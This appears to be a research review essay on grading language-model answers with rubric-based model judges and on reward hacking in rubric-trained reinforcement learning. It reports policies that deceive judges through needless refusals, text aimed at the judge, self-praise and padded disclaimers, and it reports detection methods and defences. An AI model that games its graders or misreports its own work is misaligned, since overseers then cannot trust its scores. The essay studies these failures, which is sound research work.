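For example, two graders who each mark 70% of criteria as met would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 83%, kappa is (0.83 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.60. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the expert 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the two experts about as closely as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.605 compared with 0.589 between the experts. The smaller o4-mini did about as well, at 0.603, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. This is good evidence for rubrics because GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5, whose answers it graded, and few people would trust it to replace a lawyer.

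However, kappa doesn't show which criteria the judge gets wrong. Suppose an expert marks 70 of 100 criteria as met. A judge agrees with the expert on 83 of the 100 but passes the other 17, which the expert fails and which all concern the soundness of the reasoning. The judge's kappa is about 0.52, close to the values in *PRBench*. A judge that made 17 random errors would have a similar kappa, but only training with the first judge would teach a policy that unsound reasoning passes.

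How the experts wrote their criteria also helps explain the result. *PRBench* required each criterion to contain all the information needed to apply it, and to be clear enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. One criterion penalises an answer for discussing section 355 of the US tax code where that section is irrelevant. The expert has already decided it is irrelevant, so the judge only has to check whether the answer discusses it.

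### What a criterion requires of the judge

Criteria differ in how much of the expert's work they leave to the judge.

| What the judge must do | Example | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is present | "States the sample size" | Enough to recognise it in other words |
| Compare the answer with a key | "Recommends about 150 mEq" | Enough to tell whether two statements match |
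| Establish that something is true or sound | "Makes a sound adjustment" | What the expert knows |

Rubric writers can often move a criterion up the table, as the bicarbonate rubric does by stating the dose, but only for the cases they foresee. Anyone can apply the first part of the improved tutoring criterion, "does not adjust for hours of study, or anything else the programme may change", by checking whether the plan adjusts for hours of study. But if the plan adjusts for school attendance instead, the judge has to decide without help from the criterion whether tutoring might affect attendance.

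Lin's result concerns comparison with a key. *PRBench* mostly concerns noticing, with some comparison, because its rules for writing criteria exclude much of the rest. Not all professional rubrics are like this. *PRBench* lists a smaller benchmark, ProfBench, which has 2,448 criteria for 80 tasks. According to ProfBench's subtitle, its rubrics require professional knowledge "to answer and judge".

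In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined where model judges disagree with people. They collected 2,593 human-written criteria for long research reports and had nine annotators grade reports from three AI systems. Three model judges agreed with the annotators at F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.76, averaged over the two verdicts. Most of the disagreements involved implicit criteria, which cover things the user didn't ask for but an informed reader would expect, such as a treatment's side effects.

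That is partly because the benchmark contains so many implicit criteria. Criteria about references and about combining information from several sources caused slightly more trouble relative to their number. A judge can easily notice a citation, but will find it harder to decide whether the cited work supports the claim, or whether a summary of five studies draws the right conclusion from them. These criteria are closer to the bottom row of the table.

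The annotators whom Sharma and colleagues call experts had a strong scientific background and worked on subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in each subject. The study's figures therefore measure how well a judge matches a careful, educated reader. If the judge and the annotator both miss an objection a specialist would raise, the judge still gets credit for agreeing.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that a model can supply the missing expertise by elaborating the rubric. Short, human-written examples in the criteria raised agreement by 1 to 3 points, but when a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by about 20 points.

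### When the judge disbelieves the key

A judge without expertise can grade answers against a key, but only if it accepts the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to a person who never played football. The judge was told to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference, which required no knowledge of the subject.

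When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points, depending on the dataset. Many judges rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points, so not every judge has this problem, but among the open models, size alone didn't fix it. Reasoning before the verdict had mixed effects. On one dataset, a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason lost 7 points, while the ordinary version lost 29. But when Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its loss on science questions grew from 49 to 66 points. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced that loss only to 34 points.

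A developer may want a judge to object to a false key, but a judge that does so is relying on its own beliefs, which an expert's key is meant to correct. Judges resisted more when the replacement was a famous person, and less when the question was about facts that change quickly, on which they presumably had weaker views.

This suggests that a little knowledge can be worse than none. A judge that knows the bicarbonate formula, which gives 780 mEq, may decide that the rubric's "about 150 mEq" is wrong, while a judge that doesn't know the formula has no reason to dispute it.

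In a more reassuring comparison, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and graded answers separately against the true reference and the judge's own wrong answer. Accuracy was nearly the same. The judges evidently didn't resist a true reference just because they would have answered differently, perhaps because they had no strong view on questions they got wrong. The danger is greatest for confident misconceptions, and the random replacements may exaggerate it, since real references are seldom as absurd. When the false reference was plausible, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points.

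### How reliably judges notice

Noticing can also fail if the judge is weak enough. Lin found no difference between cheap and expensive judges, but the cheap ones were recent commercial models, and Lin leaves open how much less capable a judge could be. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on physicians' criteria from HealthBench. For each of 493 criteria, another small model wrote one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge got both answers right in only 37.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

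Bagaria and colleagues then reversed the criteria and kept the answers the same. The judge gave the same verdict as before in 83% of cases for one model's answers and 68% for another's. Some of the test items may be faulty, since a small model wrote them and the researchers checked them only qualitatively. HealthBench criteria also vary in how much medical knowledge they require. Still, a judge that keeps its verdict when a criterion is reversed is hardly applying that criterion. In the training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a judge of the same size did better with rubrics than without, so a rubric may still improve a judge that applies it badly.

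Stronger judges make this kind of mistake less often, but they still make it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. They gave the judges an answer that did nothing but ask for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the answer asked a follow-up question and therefore failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met. Applying the criterion requires no medical knowledge, and its double negative probably caused the errors.

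A criterion may also leave out part of the standard that human graders use. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) included university chemistry answers in its comparison. Each criterion simply checked whether the student had made a particular point. Three language-model judges agreed with the teaching assistants on 76–79% of these criteria.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch raised a judge's accuracy on the same course from 78.0% to 80.7% by showing it five graded answers. They also cite a much smaller model that reached 86.8% after training on the course's graded answers. Part of the assistants' standard seems to be how they interpret a criterion, such as how vague a student can be and still get credit. Graded examples can convey this, but the criteria evidently didn't.

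### Judges that agree on the wrong verdict

Criteria that require the judge to determine what is true are the hardest to study, because researchers need a trustworthy verdict to compare the judge's with. Many use agreement among judges instead, but three models from different companies can give the same score and all be wrong.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives a counterexample. Asked to write an investor pitch for an education company in China, a model projected fast growth from for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren, which China had banned in 2021. Frontier judges gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections.

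Song and colleagues then had each judge write down what it knew about the subject and draw up a rubric from those notes before scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 now gave the pitch 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave it 9.9. At least two of the judges had known about the ban or could find other serious flaws, but a generic rubric hadn't prompted them to look. The remedy depends on that knowledge, because a judge that had never heard of the ban could not have included it in its notes.

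Across 100 writing tasks and 32 models, the judges ranked the models' average performance almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. The lower figure is the relevant one for training on rubric scores, because that training uses the scores of individual answers.

The judges also agreed less about better answers. The average correlation was 0.81 for models without instruction training and 0.76 for models trained to reason. For DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, it was 0.62.

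Song and colleagues take this as a sign that judges rely on shared surface cues, such as fluency and layout, which separate bad answers from good ones but not good answers from each other. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because good answers differ less in quality. The same amount of disagreement then produces a lower correlation, as the calculation with Lin's measure showed. The pattern also isn't uniform, since the lowest-scoring model had a correlation of only 0.60.

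Their other main argument has a similar weakness. For two models, agreement fell from about 0.65 to 0.48 when the judges had to draw on their own knowledge. Song and colleagues interpret this drop as the collapse of a superficial consensus. But each judge was now using its own rubric, and different criteria naturally produce different scores. Without human grades, nobody can tell which set of scores was better.

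Rao and Callison-Burch had human grades for learner essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. They compared ordinary judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. On all seven sets of graded criteria, where the judge picks a level instead of "met" or "not met", the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters.

Most worryingly, three language-model judges repeated Jev's 84 most confident wrong verdicts 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of these wrong verdicts. No jury of several judges was clearly more accurate than its best member.

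Human raters disagreed with each other on most of the items where these errors occurred, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible. Many of the criteria also concern qualities with no correct answer, such as how engaging a reply is. The finding is therefore best supported for criteria that call for judgement. It is unclear whether judges share errors to the same degree about medical or legal facts, though the pitch to investors shows that they can.

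A judge can also agree with people for superficial reasons. For one set of answers to everyday questions, Rao and Callison-Burch tried a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer. The rule predicted the human label 68.1% of the time, and no judge was significantly more accurate.

### Clearer wording and the wrong reading

Judges may disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, so Han and Kim tried using disagreement to fix a rubric without asking an expert. Five judges applied each part of the rubric to a sample of answers, and a language model rewrote the parts on which they disagreed most. Han and Kim used human grades only to check the result.

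They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two graders. On summaries of news articles, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting an equal number of other parts had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which parts the model rewrote. But the judges' agreement with the expert ratings did not improve (change of −0.007, 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

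Han and Kim point out that a procedure without human grades cannot determine which reading of an ambiguous criterion the experts intended. Suppose five judges who don't know statistics apply "makes a sound adjustment" to the flawed tutoring plan, and three pass it while two fail it. A model then rewrites the criterion as "names the variables it adjusts for and gives a reason for each". The plan does both, so all five judges now pass it. Agreement has risen from 4 of the 10 pairs of judges to all 10, but the number of correct verdicts has fallen from two to none.

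The rewritten criterion tests whether something is present rather than whether it is sound, and it was written without the expert knowledge that would have made it a good substitute. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find the unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. This saves expert time on ambiguous wording, but it can't catch mistakes that all the judges share.

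## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

The judges in *PRBench* and in Lin's experiment graded answers from models that had never been trained against them. A model trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so the judge's accuracy can fall even though the judge stays the same.

Suppose a judge grades 95% of ordinary answers correctly but only 20% of answers with a certain fault, and 2% of the untrained policy's answers have the fault. The judge's overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 20% = 93.5%. Training makes faulty answers more common because the judge passes most of them. Once 60% of answers have the fault, the judge's accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%.

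Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tested several versions of a judge on ordinary and deliberately faulty answers to questions about images. The versions were similarly accurate on ordinary answers (94.6% to 95.3%), but their false-pass rates on answers written to fool the judge ranged from 18.0% to 22.4%. The version with the highest ordinary accuracy had a false-pass rate of 21.2%, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have missed a version that was harder to fool.

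### New credits that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked what a policy learns from judges of different strength. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They did each training run twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts, but these grades were not used in training. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judges, so any difference between their scores came from how they applied the criteria.

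On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

To measure what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training judge marks as met at one check but didn't at the check before:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

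For example, the tutoring plan might change like this between two checks:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, earlier | Judge, now | Panel, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the outcome | 3 | not met | met | all accept |
| Has a control group | 5 | not met | met | two accept, one rejects |
| Makes a sound adjustment | 4 | not met | met | all reject |
| States the sample size | 2 | met | met | all reject |

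The exploitation rate is 4 ÷ (3 + 5 + 4), or 33%. The sample size doesn't count because the judge had already credited it. The control group doesn't count as a false credit because the panel is divided, and a false credit requires a unanimous rejection. This requirement keeps the estimate low.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
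| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical prompts with the weak judge. The panel gave more capable policies higher marks, but the false share of their new credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The policy still improved overall in the run with the 65% rate, where the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. On HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then dropped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Most of the real improvement came early, and false credits then made up a growing share of the remaining gains. Some new credits may also come from criteria that flip between met and not met from one check to the next.

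Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a larger decline on questions from outside the training set. They also trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the policy every 20 steps. On research questions in science, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. On difficult HealthBench questions, it peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Almost all of the training judge's errors were criteria that it counted as met and the stronger judge did not. The opposite error never made up more than 3.1% of all criteria.

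These results depend on using stronger models as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel members had F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, compared with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel, scoring just over 80 in both fields, so some of the new credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been correct. The answers the experts graded came from GPT-4 models, so the check doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained to score highly.

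### How the judges were wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds. The examples here apply them to the tutoring plan.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for an outcome and a way to measure it, and the plan gives only the outcome |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why pupils are assigned at random, and the plan assigns them without saying why |
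| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a sound adjustment, and the plan makes an unsound one |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limitations of grading with rubrics rather than one model's blind spots.

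Their method made that conclusion more likely. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each false credit, under instructions to describe the logical form of the mistake and leave out the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the explanations into categories, which therefore can't show how often the judge lacked the necessary medical or scientific knowledge. A judge that accepts one concept in place of another may have read carelessly or may lack the knowledge to tell them apart, and more careful reading would fix only the carelessness.

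### Better scores for worse answers

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly, by improving what the rubric covers at the expense of what it leaves out. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues collected answers to 500 medical prompts from the original model and from the policy trained under the strong judge. The three panel models graded both answers to each prompt with the rubric, then compared them without it.

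With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show where the answers changed:

| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

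A stronger training judge reduced this damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one, on a slightly different measurement. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31.

The judges without the rubric also had criteria, however. They were told to rate these qualities, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it disadvantages a policy that has learned to write at length. Different instructions could have produced a figure other than 78.4%. The comparison shows that the rubric and a sensible general standard disagreed on most answers. Physicians would have to compare the answers to establish which were better for patients.

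Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put much more weight on including desired content than on avoiding faults. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing a fact, a disclaimer or a stylistic feature, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while absence criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%.

During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At these weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the score and the second subtracts about 0.2. Even a policy that failed every absence criterion would lose only 4.4 points. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to any answer without assessing the patient's risks. The share of these criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

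The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to how many presence criteria the answer met (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. At the same error rate, an answer that grows from 10 claims to 28 goes from one wrong claim to about three. A presence criterion can reward each added fact, and an added mistake usually doesn't lower the score.

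This explanation is plausible but unproven. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they didn't test the explanation directly by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They found a similar but weaker pattern on HealthBench, where absence criteria have 22.5% of the weight. This weaker pattern doesn't show that better-balanced rubrics reduce the damage, because the policy they tested there had trained on the original rubrics.

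Rebalancing would also require a more knowledgeable judge. Rubric writers can't list every way an answer might be wrong, so they would need catch-all criteria such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", which only a judge who knows medicine can apply.

### Noticing the problem during training

A developer who can afford only a weak judge for training may not be able to pay a panel to monitor every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no judge at all, which they call the self-internalization gap. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable those same answers are when the policy sees only the prompt:

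gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric)

A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write the same answers from the prompt alone as it would if it could see the rubric.

The rubric-guided answers make a useful target because they were good even before training, when the panel gave them 0.75 in medicine and the policy's ordinary answers only 0.25. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked. The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four main runs. The training judge's own score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it did not indicate that the panel's score had peaked.

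The signal measures how closely the policy's answers resemble ones written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

It is hard to test a warning signal when nobody knows exactly when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by building a known fault into the reward:

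reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has a chosen feature, otherwise 0)

The feature was either certain words, a particular layout, a tone of good wishes, or praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two kinds of task. They considered hacking to have started once the bonus had visibly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

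They also measured whether each feature went along with good work during the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

odds ratio = (odds that a successful answer has the feature) ÷ (odds that an unsuccessful answer has it)

| Feature | Instruction following: odds ratio, start of hacking | Health questions: odds ratio, start of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09, step 116 | 0.91, step 91 |
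| Layout | 0.86, step 301 | no hacking |
| Self-praise | 0.53, step 478 | 0.57, step 460 |
| Good wishes | no hacking | 1.02, step 68 |

On each kind of task, the policy exploited a feature sooner when it was more common in good answers. Training for good work makes such a feature more frequent, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. It would be a problem for the tutoring judge, because adjustments of any kind are probably more common in good plans early in training.

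The policy scored 42.8 on health questions before training. Training without a planted fault raised that score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise instead lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones to identify the policy's likely shortcut, counts how often that shortcut appears and estimates when it took hold. With the best underlying model, these estimates of timing were off by an average of 20 training steps. General coding agents were off by 33 to 70, and two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

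The agent had to find only one planted fault per run, and a careful reader could see any of these faults without specialist knowledge. A growing tendency to adjust for variables that the treatment changes would be harder to recognise. The agent might notice that adjustments had become more common, but it would need to know statistics to tell whether that was an improvement.

### Judges that reason before scoring

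A judge that reasons before scoring an answer might be harder to exploit than one that scores it directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller judges of both kinds to reproduce the scores of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used these judges to train policies.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge (out of 100) | Policy's final score from reference judge |
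|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, scores directly with a rubric | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasons, saw only the reference judge's scores | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasons, also learned from its reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasons, also learned from its reasoning | 89.3 | high |

Agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers didn't predict the result of training. The reference judge's rubrics brought the 14B judge closer to the reference, but the policy still learned to exploit it. When Liu and colleagues gave the same rubrics to a 14B judge without special training, its agreement rose much more, from 41.7 to 60.9. A developer who saw only that improvement would probably have expected the rubrics to help more in training than they did.

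The high scores in the last two rows reflect a worse failure. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently deceived the reference judge. Its answers combined needless refusals, text aimed at the judge and favourable self-assessments. Warning the judge about this pattern in its instructions didn't stop it.

The 8-billion-parameter policy also deceived GPT-4.1 in Arena-Hard, a public test that compares answers side by side. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The small judges may have inherited the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, which would explain why the same answers fooled both. But GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so different models must share some of these weaknesses.

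This complicates the use of stronger models to detect hacking. If their scores fall while the training judge's score rises, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the policy may be improving or may have found answers that fool every judge. In this case, people had to read the answers to find out which.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to add a criterion against each exploit that developers notice. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, found that their policy had started to add statements about how well it had followed the instructions, which misled the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring the answer to omit such statements and the other requiring it to end properly. They report that this solved the problem, but give examples rather than measurements. The method also can't address exploits that nobody has noticed.

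He and colleagues also strengthened the judge by training it on experts' verdicts. Its agreement with people rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. When they rewarded the policy only for meeting every criterion, it scored 58.1% on their benchmark, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. Part of that advantage is unsurprising because the benchmark also requires answers to meet every criterion, but the rule does stop a policy from making up for a serious fault by meeting easy criteria.

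Yu and colleagues use a program to judge whether an answer meets a criterion wherever possible. When a criterion has a definite answer, a language model extracts the relevant value from the policy's answer, and the program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. For the bicarbonate question, the language model would extract the recommended dose, and the program would check whether it was about 150 mEq.

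The full method still wrongly passed 18.0% of answers written to fool the judge. Removing the program raised that rate to 21.2%, and showing the model the correct values raised it to 22.4%. The method helps only where a criterion has a value to extract, as 61% of the criteria did in Yu and colleagues' test set of image questions. A criterion such as "makes a sound adjustment" has no such value, so a judge would still have to decide whether an answer meets it.

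Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed rubric. *Rubric Dropout* therefore removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns credit only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many respects still scores well. The wording of the criteria stays fixed, whereas other methods rewrite them during training.

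For the 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. Scores still declined, but more slowly. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Without dropout, the score had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout did. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when the score has peaked. Another approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers, produced a lower score on medical questions than leaving the rubric unchanged.

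A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. If a second check confirms the defect, the model revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric only requires the answer to name the capital of France, so an answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also requires the correct location. When the model writes these flawed answers, it acts like an opponent in a debate, except that its target is the rubric.

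The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best earlier method. Training against them also produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and repaired the rubrics. If it can't detect that adjusting for hours of study ruins the tutoring plan, it won't generate that attack, and it would reject the defect as harmless if someone else raised it.

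## Should the criteria be fixed before the answer is seen?

*RubricArmor* repairs a rubric before training starts, so it covers only the faults that a model predicts. A developer could instead write criteria after reading the policy's answers, which can cover faults that nobody predicted.

The argument for fixing criteria early is familiar from medicine. Researchers register the outcome a drug trial will measure before it begins, because anyone who picks the outcome afterwards can usually find one on which the drug looks good. Similarly, a grader who likes an answer can pick the criteria it happens to meet. A fixed rubric prevents this, applies the same criteria to every answer, and needs to be audited only once.

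### What a fixed rubric leaves undecided

A fixed list of criteria can still leave the result open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A describes walking and taking the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | One weighting | Another weighting |
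|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | – | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | met | – | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | – | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | – | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Result | | | A wins, 0.70 to 0.30 | B wins, 0.70 to 0.30 |

If the rubric doesn't rank its criteria, both weightings are consistent with it, so a judge that names a winner has added its own value judgement, usually without saying so.

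To measure how often this happens, Pan and colleagues gave six open models, with reasoning switched off, the correct verdicts on five criteria for pairs of answers. The models had to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on some criterion, they had to call the comparison undetermined. The instructions prohibited weighting the criteria or taking a majority vote. All six models were correct on every pair where the criteria didn't conflict, but on the 1,345 pairs where they did, the models named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. When a model chose the same winner with the answers in either order, it was always the answer that was better on more criteria, which is the one a majority vote would pick.

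Reasoning reduced these violations to 2 in 9,720 judgements. But the judge needs a rule to follow. When the instructions contained the rule, GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers and named no winner in 400 conflicts. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice.

A weighted rubric, like the one for the tutoring plan, avoids this problem because the weights always produce a result. Someone still has to choose the weights, and a developer who is unsure could specify a range for each. Pan and colleagues tried this on human comparisons with four criteria, letting each weight vary between 0.20 and 0.40. An answer that wins on three criteria and loses on one then wins under every permitted weighting, since the three winning weights add up to at least 0.60. This settled another 2.5% of the comparisons,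 but the results contradicted the person's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for comparisons that needed no weights.

The choice of who marks the criteria made a much larger difference. In another dataset, four people compared the same answers. The strict rule contradicted a person's overall preference 0.6% of the time when it used that person's own marks, and 28.8% when it used the average marks of the other three. A fixed rubric therefore treats answers equally only to the extent that its graders read it the same way.

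### Criteria that change during training

Fixed criteria also lose their usefulness as the policy improves. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that a rubric may be so strict early in training that every answer scores badly, and so easy later that most answers satisfy it. In both cases the scores barely differ, so the policy learns little from them. In the later stage it may also turn to shortcuts.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria during training. One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. The rubric gives full marks both to an answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and to one that adds a true but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

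At each training step, their method collects answers from the current policy and from an earlier version of it. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After it merges duplicates, about eight new criteria join the human-written ones. The justification is a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect the policy:

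error in the training update ≤ (typical size of the policy's gradient) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

Each missing criterion the method finds lowers this limit. However, the proof assumes that the judge marks criteria correctly, and it does not cover added criteria that are wrong.

A 7-billion-parameter policy won 46.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval with human-written rubrics alone and 55.0% with the added criteria. Longer answers seem to account for much of the gain, because the length-corrected win rates are 28.0% and 30.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four more correct answers out of 198.

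The method can't find a fault that both answers share. Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini to base every criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge. If both tutoring plans wrongly adjust for hours of study, they don't differ on that point, so o3-mini has no basis for a criterion about it.

In *DR Tulu*, a model searches the web for each question before training and writes criteria from what it finds. These criteria apply throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's latest reports and writes new criteria that reward useful discoveries or penalise bad behaviour. One such behaviour was copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. To limit compute, the method keeps only the new criteria on which the reports' scores vary most.

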